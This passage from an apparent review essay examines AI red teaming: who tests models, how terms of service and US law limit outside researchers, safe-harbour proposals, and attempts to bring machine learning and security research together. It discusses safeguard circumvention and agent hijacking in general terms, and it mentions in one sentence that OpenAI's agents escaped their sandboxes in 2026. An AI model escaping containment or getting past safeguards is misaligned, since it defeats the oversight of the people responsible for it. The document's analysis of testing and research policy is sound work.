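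Some people inside AI companies disliked the term for a different reason. One who worked on responsible AI said that applying it to offensive content "does cast our users as the adversary". A person with an eating disorder who asks a chatbot for diet advice isn't attacking anything, and a tester who thinks only about attackers may never try that conversation. Another interviewee, an academic who audits algorithms, argued that testing before release can't show which failures people will encounter, because testers don't use the product in their daily lives.

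The table compares three uses of the term, based mainly on the accounts of Singh and colleagues.

| | Security testers | AI companies testing prompts | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | An organisation, including its staff and routines | A model's answers | The model, the company behind it and the people it affects |
| Whose behaviour matters | An attacker with a goal | Usually a hostile user | Ordinary users as well as attackers |
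| Who is qualified | Trained testers | Employees, invited experts and hired crowdworkers | Also people who know the harm from their work or lives |
| What counts as failure | A breach of security policy | A breach of the company's rules for the model | A harm, which people may define differently |

Security testers and social scientists both think that typing prompts into a finished model is too narrow a test, and both want to examine the organisation around the model as well. They differ mainly over who should decide what counts as a failure. Singh and colleagues use a distinction from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of published practice, between risks that people define the same way and risks that they define differently. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't reveal a customer's private data, so a trained tester can report a leak without consulting anyone. But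 people disagree about whether an answer is fair to both sides of a political dispute, so the result depends on who does the testing.

Singh and colleagues identify three kinds of relevant expertise: knowledge of how models work, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and knowledge of what particular groups find harmful. Roxana Daneshjou, a physician who also works on machine learning, told them that models could do well on medical exam questions that didn't reflect the practice of medicine. A community college student at DEF CON asked a model about her small hometown in India, which an American security tester probably wouldn't have tried, and got a vague, general answer.

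These examples show that different people ask different questions, but not how much this affects safety. A vague answer about a small town is a fairly minor failure. A stronger test would give several teams the same model and the same amount of time, vary only who was on each team, and have independent judges rate the failures each team found. Singh and colleagues did not attempt this. Until someone does, the case for wider participation depends more on fairness than on evidence that it finds more dangerous faults.

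*Experimental Publics*, a paper on public red teaming, distinguishes feedback used to improve a model from feedback that forms part of a public debate. Participants at most events give the first kind. Singh and colleagues note that organisers invite the public to test finished systems, after others have decided what to build.

### Red teaming as a source of authority

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that red teaming has gained more authority than its results deserve because companies can tell customers and governments that they have tested their models. Both work in security studies, a branch of political science, at Charles University in Prague. They draw on Didier Bigo, who studied how officials and companies deal with subjects such as terrorism and migration. In Bigo's account, organisations that carry out routines for managing a danger put themselves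 in a position to say how dangerous it is and when people are safe.

Spelda and Stritecky first explain why testing can't guarantee safety. Developers train a model on human judgements about which answers are better, ask testers to find the bad behaviour that remains, then repeat the training. The judgements are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and the model may generalise wrongly from them. The tests can't cover everything. Even an ordinary program with 50 independent yes-or-no choices has 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, possible paths, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. A language model accepts almost any text, so testers see a far smaller share of what it might do.

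Testers can estimate how often a model fails on requests like the ones they tried, but that estimate is a poor guide to how often a deliberate attacker would succeed. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies made up for this with announcements about responsible development, backed by a visible routine of training and testing. They point to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave red teaming a central place, as a sign that the government had accepted this routine as good enough.

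Their reasoning about tests is sound, but their political argument has less support. It relies on company statements, policy documents and other people's research, with no evidence from the officials who wrote the order. Those officials may have chosen red teaming because they knew it from cybersecurity, where it had a long record, or because nobody could offer anything better. The order also required NIST to develop standards for the tests, which suggests that the officials did not think existing practice was sufficient. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act still requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose how they test those models against attack.

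*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* is less critical of the companies. It accepts that they may use red teaming effectively in private, but it found that published exercises differed in purpose, methods and what happened to the results. It concludes that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", protection that looks better than it is.

Spelda and Stritecky want more kinds of people to take part in the tests and in the judgements used for training. They argue only that the practice should be equitable while nothing better exists, not that this would make the tests complete. They also suggest replacing some general models with small, specialised ones, such as one LinkedIn built to match candidates with jobs. With fewer tasks to test, developers could more easily identify the people affected and consult them. This is plausible, but the supporting figures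 cover cost and performance, not safety. Specialised models would also do little for people who want a general assistant.

### Who does the testing

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) treat red teaming as a job. All four work at Microsoft Research, but they state that the essay doesn't rest on internal information from Microsoft or on any particular empirical study. It draws on their earlier studies of content moderation and similar work. They compare testers with the moderators who remove violent or abusive posts from social media. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers' instincts about what was harmful, and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. The companies later passed much of the moderation to contractors, often overseas, who had less job security.

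Gillespie and colleagues see the same arrangements developing in AI. Employees have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a testing assignment or discuss it publicly. Outside experts bring other knowledge, and companies sometimes give them free access or prestige instead of money. Contractors and crowdworkers cost less and have the least protection. Volunteers can bring a wider range of experience, but they depend on the company to give them access and to act on what they find. Asking people from marginalised groups to test a model for output that insults them can also be exploitative, particularly if they are unpaid.

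The work can be distressing. A tester may have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker, write what that person would write, and read the model's reply. Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. They acknowledge that there was little research on testers, so they base the warning largely on studies of moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. They also criticise the organisers of one event for concluding that it was safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. Participants may not have wanted to be seen asking for help.

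Confidentiality agreements affect what testers report as well as what they publish. Some contractors told Singh and colleagues that they had not reported a safety problem to the company that hired them, because the agreement might then have prevented them from writing or speaking about it later.

Gillespie and colleagues report that more than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, mostly people with backgrounds in cybersecurity or in enforcing the rules of online platforms. They also report that Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers for an early experiment and that more than 2,000 volunteers took part at DEF CON in 2023. They don't break these totals down by country, gender or employer. Singh and colleagues describe their interviewees' jobs, but they found their sample through personal contacts, so it can't show the makeup of the whole workforce. The evidence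 on participation is therefore thin, and the common claim that red teams lack diversity rests more on reports from people in the field than on counts.

It is also hard to say whose harms receive too little attention. In 2024 Gillespie and colleagues complained that many red teams worried more about "ungrounded, existential risks" than about present harms. The more dramatic risks are harder to call ungrounded since OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes in 2026, but the escape doesn't show that companies had been giving enough attention to harassment or discrimination. Testers have limited time, and a company that chooses them mainly for knowledge of computer intrusion will probably learn most about intrusion.

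### The law and the terms of service

People who test a model without an invitation take legal risks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe these risks in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, on behalf of 23 researchers in AI, security and law. One of the 23, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, also helped lead the study by Singh and colleagues, so the two works are not entirely independent.

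In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. It is unclear how this applies to a subscriber who tricks a chatbot. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by using information for a forbidden purpose if they are allowed to access it. But the court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a company might argue that a model's safeguards are such a lock. As a sign that companies might use such arguments, Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's accusation that the *New York Times*, which had sued it over copyright, hacked OpenAI's model to obtain evidence.

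Terms of service are a more immediate obstacle than either law, and participants in a study of security researchers described in Lawfare mentioned them more often. The leading AI companies' terms prohibited much of what a tester needs to do, such as getting past safeguards or producing hateful text, and allowed the companies to close testers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and each new account cost money. Only three of the seven companies whose policies the team examined appeared to have an appeals process.

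Several companies already promised not to sue security researchers, but these promises covered only traditional security flaws. They protected a researcher who found a way into other customers' accounts, but not one who found that a chatbot would write threats in a less common language. The disputed boundary between safety and security therefore determined which researchers could work without fear of a lawsuit or a ban.

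Fear of a ban also influenced what people studied. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers ran milder tests than the ones they thought important, or worked with text when images would have been more revealing. Many used Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test on their own computers without risking an account. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers without connections to leading laboratories also worried about their chances of getting a job there. Company access programmes didn't solve the problem, since knowing an employee seemed to help applicants, and some programmes never told people they had been rejected.

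This evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 researchers and their colleagues. The 23 acknowledge that it leaves out people who never began such research, who may have been the most affected. It shows that bans happened and that some researchers changed their plans, but not how much research the companies prevented.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The rules would typically require researchers to leave other people's data alone, report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The company would not be the only one to decide what counted as good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also avoid closing these researchers' accounts, and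 would reinstate any it had closed by mistake.

Companies might object that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards, so a criminal who used a flaw to steal money would not be protected. This reply works fairly well for the legal promise, because lawsuits come after the event. It is less convincing for account suspensions, because the company may have to act within minutes and sees only a series of suspicious requests.

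They therefore suggest letting universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would reduce the companies' power to favour their friends, but it would also favour people with institutional backing over independent testers, such as the artist whom Midjourney suspended. Their other suggestion, an appeals process, would help those testers more, but only after they had lost access.

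Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal charges. In some places, producing certain images is a crime regardless of purpose, so Longpre and colleagues also asked governments for guidance. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal protection to some academic research on model safety.

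### The position in 2026

Legal protection for outside researchers is still mostly voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with people who find flaws in their systems, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. It covers both unexpected behaviour and traditional security flaws, so these companies no longer treat the two differently.

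Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy didn't necessarily cover all research on AI (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for clearer guidance but hadn't received it. CyberScoop also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selected its own network of testers, some of whom worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asked researchers to do only what was needed to prove a flaw existed, and to coordinate with the company before publishing it.

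Researchers have also sought an exemption from Section 1201 of the DMCA. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. In October 2024 the government refused to add one for research on the trustworthiness of AI. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption.

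The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning behind the refusal because it clarified that common methods of testing AI don't violate Section 1201. If so, researchers don't need the exemption, but they can still lose their accounts. The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the first comments on ten groups of proposed exemptions are due on 7 December 2026, and the resulting exemptions will run from October 2027.

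Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, it let about 100 named American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. For a few days, only testers who worked for one of these organisations could use the model, which would have excluded most university researchers and almost everyone outside the United States. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

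## Attempts to bring the communities together

Organisers have been urging machine learning and security researchers to work together since at least the NIPS workshop of 2007. Unlike outside testers, who need access that only companies and governments can grant, these researchers need nobody's permission to collaborate. From 2021, efforts to bring them together included a week-long seminar, a new conference, reports for funders and a ranked agenda for the whole field. Governments also changed some of the boundaries between disciplines when they renamed their AI safety institutes. Few organisers said beforehand what would count as success, so most of the evidence about results is indirect.

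### The Dagstuhl seminar of 2022

Twenty-four researchers spent a week in July 2022 at Schloss Dagstuhl, where a similar group had met ten years earlier. Five of the 24 worked for companies, including Google, Facebook and Huawei. *Security of Machine Learning*, the report on the week by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, describes a programme built around practical questions, such as which attacks were likely to happen and which defences would be useful against them. The first talk presented a survey by Grosse and colleagues of 139 practitioners, many of whom did not expect an attack. Participants from industry repeatedly remarked during the week that "real attackers guess", according to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues.

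One working group tried to explain why so few academics test real systems. Most of these systems are closed, so a researcher who fools one may not know whether the model or some other component failed. Testing without the owner's consent can cause legal trouble, while getting consent can take months and require a confidentiality agreement. The owner may also update the system before the researchers finish. The reward is small, because other researchers can't repeat or improve on an attack once the owner has fixed the flaw. The group cited four papers on attacks against real products, and each had fewer than 60 citations.

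Another group looked for a common measure of how hard an attack is. Its members pointed out that the difficulty depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to get one particular film past a copyright filter faces the typical difficulty of an attack. Someone who wants to post any nude images can pick the ones that get through most easily, so only the easiest attacks matter. The group considered computing costs and the price of opening new accounts, but decided that money and effort were usually too hard to quantify. It settled on the number of queries as the most useful measure in most cases.

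A week after the seminar, two of the participants, Giovanni Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi, discussed on a call whether real attackers compute gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident attributed to adversarial examples. They then wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* with three of the seminar's industry participants and a sixth author who had not attended. Two of the industry participants, David Freeman of Facebook and Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock, had belonged to the group that settled on counting queries. The paper argued that counting queries was not enough, because it leaves out people's time and expertise.

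This paper is the best evidence that any of the meetings changed research. Participants in the seminar had identified lack of access as an obstacle, and within months a joint team was able to describe Facebook's defences against spam and examine a security company's phishing data. Some of the participants already knew one another, so a similar paper might have appeared anyway, but according to the slides this one came directly out of the seminar.

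The paper's effect on other researchers is less clear. Raff and colleagues used it in their advice to companies. The paper also recommended that companies pay outsiders who find flaws, simplify their procedures for research partnerships and publish outlines of how their systems work. It recommended that researchers publish their code, which only half of the papers surveyed had done. The team proposed borrowing "just culture", the practice of learning from mistakes instead of looking for someone to blame, so that people would be less afraid of others finding errors in their code. Repeating the survey for later years would show whether security conferences now publish more work on complete systems.

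### A conference for both fields

Researchers who work on both machine learning and security used to have to choose between machine learning conferences and security conferences. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) invited papers for a new conference, SaTML, meant to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community". He and Patrick McDaniel, a security researcher then at Pennsylvania State University, chaired the first programme committee. The conference took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023, and Apruzzese presented the paper on real attackers there.

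The second SaTML conference, held in Toronto in April 2024, published 34 papers (Wyllie, 2024, *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*). The four leading security conferences had averaged about 29 papers a year on attacks and defences for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. SaTML therefore added substantially to a small field, although some of its papers were about privacy or fairness. It was still far smaller than the main machine learning conferences.

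The Toronto programme covered more than attacks and defences. Somesh Jha, a computer security researcher, spoke about watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as the work of an AI system. He explained how people could remove them and suggested that AI companies were more worried about forgery, since someone could put a company's watermark on a libellous article and sue. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias and accountability, spoke about audits and the people whom AI systems harm most often. Papernot told Wyllie that the community that had formed at workshops and other fields' conferences now had "its own home".

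SaTML has since met in Copenhagen in 2025 and Munich in 2026. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), a page from a Berlin research institute, names Konrad Rieck and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University as programme chairs for Munich. The IEEE call for the 2025 conference repeated the aim of a unified community. The IEEE announcement for 2026 instead described the aim as bringing together researchers and practitioners from universities and industry to make machine learning more trustworthy. The organisers may have thought the community now existed, or they may simply have reworded the text.

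Four SaTML conferences in four years show demand for the venue, but a new venue can also create a third community between the two older ones. Researchers who compare conferences already disagree about which field SaTML belongs to. Many of these attempts involved the same people. Rieck called for interdisciplinary research in 2011, helped to organise the Dagstuhl seminar and chaired SaTML's programme. McDaniel led a report for research funders, to which Jha contributed, before becoming a chair of the first SaTML.

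A third community would be useful to its members, who would get reviewers familiar with their subject and publications that count towards a job. But it would do little to change what reviewers reward at NeurIPS or USENIX Security, where most of this research appears, so it couldn't by itself create the incentives for defence research that Zhang wants. If SaTML is joining the fields, researchers who publish only in machine learning or only in security should increasingly cite its papers, which would be fairly easy to check with citation data.

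The ACM is planning another such venue, TRUST 2027, a conference that will cover machine learning, cybersecurity, computer systems, policy and education, with six main symposia and 30 tracks on newer subjects. Its breadth may attract people who wouldn't attend a security conference, but with so many tracks, they could spend the whole event among colleagues from their own field.

### Advice to funders and governments

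Funders can reach more researchers than conferences can, because a grant programme can require applicants to work with another discipline. In 2021 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its German counterpart, the DFG, held workshops to decide what research was needed on cybersecurity and machine learning. The resulting report, *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document* (McDaniel, Holz and colleagues, 2021), said that "fragmented communities and approaches" were making the problems worse. Three of its twelve main contributors were legal scholars, which is unusual for a document on this subject.

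McDaniel and colleagues gave the example of formal verification and machine learning, whose researchers rarely published in the same places. Verification methods could handle only small models, while the models companies used were growing quickly. They proposed designing models from the start to be easier to verify, much as engineers design hardware and software together. They also suggested that both fields work on a shared challenge, such as proving that an aircraft's control system is safe when it includes a learned model.

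The legal scholars' influence is clearest in the sections on privacy and fairness. "Privacy" has both legal and technical definitions, and the legal ones differ between Germany and the United States. A programmer could satisfy a mathematical definition and still build something illegal. The report therefore recommended comparing definitions before trying to turn them into code, and involving political scientists, sociologists and philosophers as well.

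McDaniel and colleagues left specific tasks to others, which makes it hard to check whether anyone followed their advice. The NSF later acted contrary to that advice by excluding work on adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems. It may have had good administrative reasons, since it funds security research through other programmes, but the exclusion kept apart two subjects that the report had treated together.

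In the same month as the Dagstuhl seminar, research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held a workshop for academics, lawyers, government officials, and security staff and AI testers from companies. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) presents the recommendations that most participants supported. These included closer work between cybersecurity practitioners and researchers who study attacks on AI, mainly to identify realistic threats. The report cites an estimate that attacks and defences made up less than 1% of academic AI research, so there were few specialists to collaborate with.

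The participants' most practical suggestion was to extend procedures that security teams already use. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. A companion system scores each flaw's severity, and a third procedure governs how the finder and the software company share information before publication. Participants thought these procedures could cover many flaws in AI systems and that a separate set was unnecessary.

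Musser and colleagues acknowledged that flaws in AI models can be hard to define and fix. A software company can usually fix a flaw by changing some code, whereas fixing a model may require expensive retraining that makes it less accurate. A company that updates its model every week may accidentally remove a flaw and later bring it back. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Wearing sunglasses makes face recognition less reliable, for example, but few people would call that an attack. Companies would therefore often have to leave a vulnerable model running and limit the damage it could do. They warned companies not to give this work to existing security teams without more training and resources.

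It also recommended that researchers who study attacks consult people who study bias in AI. Participants thought that weaknesses in models were in some ways more like bias than like ordinary software flaws, because model weaknesses and bias can both come from poor data and design choices and are hard to remove afterwards. Few other proposals for cooperation between machine learning and security involve other fields in solving a technical problem.

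Later cooperation is hard to attribute to the report. Security and machine learning researchers have since worked together on protecting agents, including on CaMeL, but by then companies were giving language models access to email and files. This gave both groups an urgent shared problem, which may have encouraged them to cooperate more than any recommendation did.

At the NSF's request, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a meeting in Washington on 20 and 21 April 2026 to identify research priorities. The programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), set aside 100 minutes for defining AI security and distinguishing it from traditional cybersecurity and AI safety. Other sessions covered threat models, agents, evaluation methods and the use of older security principles such as least privilege.

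Twenty-two years after the first research on evading spam filters, the organisers evidently thought that the definition of AI security was still unsettled. The three panellists in the session on definitions were the head of an AI security team at the chip maker Qualcomm, a specialist in detecting manipulated images and video, and a professor of computer security. None of them came from an AI safety organisation, although the session was supposed to cover how AI security and AI safety differ. Audience members could join the discussion for the last 40 minutes.

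### A ranked agenda

*AI Security Priorities* addressed a different problem, the lack of a common view of what to do first. Gekker and colleagues first used five interviews to help draw up a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop where 14 experts added to the list and scored each project for importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort the projects would take, and two researchers counted existing work on each. The final list had 68 projects.

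The calculation gave extra weight to enthusiasm. Experts scored importance from 1 to 5, but the researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

The last term divides the credit for solving a problem among all the projects working on it, including the new one. Someone who starts a fourth project, for example, gets a quarter of the credit.

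A few votes could greatly change the ranking. If all 14 people scored a project, one person's change from 4 to 5 would raise its average by 90/14, or about 6.4 points. The ten most important projects scored between 35.2 and 46.9, so two such changes would move the tenth project into first place. When some participants left a score blank, each remaining vote counted for more. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which projects belong near the top than of their order.

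A national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems ranked first for importance. The measures most likely to connect the communities ranked higher for cost-effectiveness than for importance. A shared collection of security tools and teaching materials ranked first for cost-effectiveness, but its importance score of 8.75 was a quarter of that of the tenth project on the importance list. Shared terminology ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness, with an importance score of 15.2. The experts seem to have regarded these measures as cheap and useful, but less important than protecting AI companies from foreign governments.

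That preference may reflect who took part. Seven of the 14 workshop participants came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Eight were experts in cybersecurity and AI, three in AI policy and national security, and three in both areas. The published breakdown has no category for law, social science or ethics, though the policy experts may have included lawyers. People who study discrimination or working conditions would probably have ranked the projects differently. Gekker and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and acknowledge that this may have biased the sample.

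Some members of the team also had relevant commercial interests. Staff at Irregular, which sells red teaming and security assessments, helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and specifications for high-quality red teaming then ranked second for cost-effectiveness. RAND, the research organisation that employed several of the team, sensibly had independent reviewers check whether the method or the recommendations favoured those interests. Many people with no product to sell would also want better red teaming, but a team without such interests might have started with a different list of projects.

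Gekker and colleagues make modest proposals on terminology: a public glossary, surveys of how people use the main terms, and workshops for researchers in security, safety and ethics. Alignment, for instance, can mean that a model follows its user's wishes or that it follows the values of society. A glossary could help people who unknowingly use the word differently, but not those who understand each other and disagree about which aim is better. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend recording such disagreements instead of trying to resolve them through definitions. They also propose testing whether new definitions improve understanding, which few terminology projects do.

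### Institutes with new names

Governments can change what counts as safety or security work much faster than researchers can. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

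Kyle was largely right about the technical work, as the institute continued to work on both security and safety. Under its old name, it had already tested how easily people could get past the safeguards of leading models, and in May 2024 it reported that every model it tested was highly vulnerable. Under the new name, it helped to run the 2025 experiment on poisoned training documents, which is security research. In July 2025 it also launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment, which many people would call safety.

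The new name had more effect on disciplines outside both fields. Musser and colleagues had recommended two years earlier that security researchers learn from people who study bias. The British announcement excluded bias from the institute's focus, which made such cooperation less likely there. A researcher who studies how a hiring system treats women may have useful experience with poor training data, but would now have less reason to apply to work at the institute.

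In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name contained neither "safety" nor "security". The department told the centre to test AI systems for dangers to national security and examine foreign models for backdoors and other threats. It also told the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task that is about trade more than research.

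Some of the American work also continued after the change of name. NIST had published its experiments on hijacking agents in January 2025, before the change. In September the renamed centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which again tested whether attackers could hijack agents built on them. The method was similar, but comparing American and Chinese products had become a more prominent purpose. Neither government presented its change of name as a way to bring research communities together, and there is no sign that either change did so.

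### The case against merging

Most of these projects assume that the communities should be closer, but reviewing is one of the good reasons to keep them separate. Security reviewers want papers to consider a realistic attacker who knows the defence, while machine learning reviewers want comparisons with earlier methods on the same data. A joint committee might demand both from every paper. This would probably affect defence papers most, because defences already have to meet a higher standard of proof than attacks.

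Apruzzese described a related problem at Dagstuhl. Leading security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, each time objecting partly that it lacked details about its datasets. The details were in the appendix, which the reviewers had apparently not read. Papers that used familiar image collections, however, could appear at leading conferences with hardly any description of their data. His experience shows that reviewers find it easier to trust what they know. In a merged field, reviewers would have to judge a wider range of subjects and would each know a smaller share of them. But the conferences that rejected his paper already specialised in security, so keeping the fields separate doesn't guarantee reviewers who know the data.

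Cooperation also takes time. Five research communities can form ten pairs, each with its own misunderstandings to clear up. Busy people may decline even a small request. Gekker and colleagues invited 30 experts to their first interviews and five took part, then sent about 20 invitations for the later ones and seven took part. A week-long seminar for 24 researchers takes almost half a year of working time in total before any project starts. This is probably not worthwhile if the seminar only produces another call for dialogue, but it may be if it leads to data from real systems, as it did in 2022.

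Rival groups can also catch each other's mistakes. Suppose researchers in either field would overlook a particular flaw in a new defence 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both groups will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they merge and adopt the same tests, the figure could return to 30%. The two fields share some ideas and datasets, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but differences in what they overlook help to explain why outsiders have been so good at breaking published defences.

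McDaniel and colleagues made a similar argument about countries. They expected American and German funding to produce different methods and results on the same questions, and saw this as an advantage. Gekker and colleagues likewise warned that agreeing on standard terms too early can suppress useful differences in approach.

The benefit of rival approaches depends on researchers reading one another's work. The two discoveries of 2013, by Biggio's group and Szegedy's group, support having rival approaches, although the later rediscoveries that Biggio and Roli complained about count against it. Fields that have no contact with each other duplicate work and gain little from their different approaches.

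A merger of the two communities might be unequal, because machine learning conferences publish far more papers than security conferences do. If the combined field drew its reviewers from each community in the same proportion, they would probably give more weight to benchmark scores and less to whether the attackers are realistic. Security researchers would then have fewer places to publish criticism of unrealistic threat models.

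These objections apply mainly to common conferences and standards, and less to joint work on a particular system. For agents that might attack the computers they run on, Gekker and colleagues recommend that every project include both machine learning and cybersecurity experts. Machine learning experts know how models behave and how that behaviour changes as models become more capable, so a team without them may miss how the threat will develop. Cybersecurity experts know how to find a way into a system and prove that it works. Without that knowledge, the project may produce an analysis that is too abstract to use.

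Companies can bring the two communities together more easily than universities can, because they can assign experts from both to the same product. Musser and colleagues advised companies to include specialists in attacks on models at every stage of development, instead of leaving security to a separate team at the end. As an example of why timing matters, they noted that many machine learning libraries resize images in a way that attackers can exploit. Safer methods exist, but a model trained on images resized one way works poorly on images resized another way, so switching later may require retraining. A security specialist who joins at the start can have the setting changed with almost no effort.
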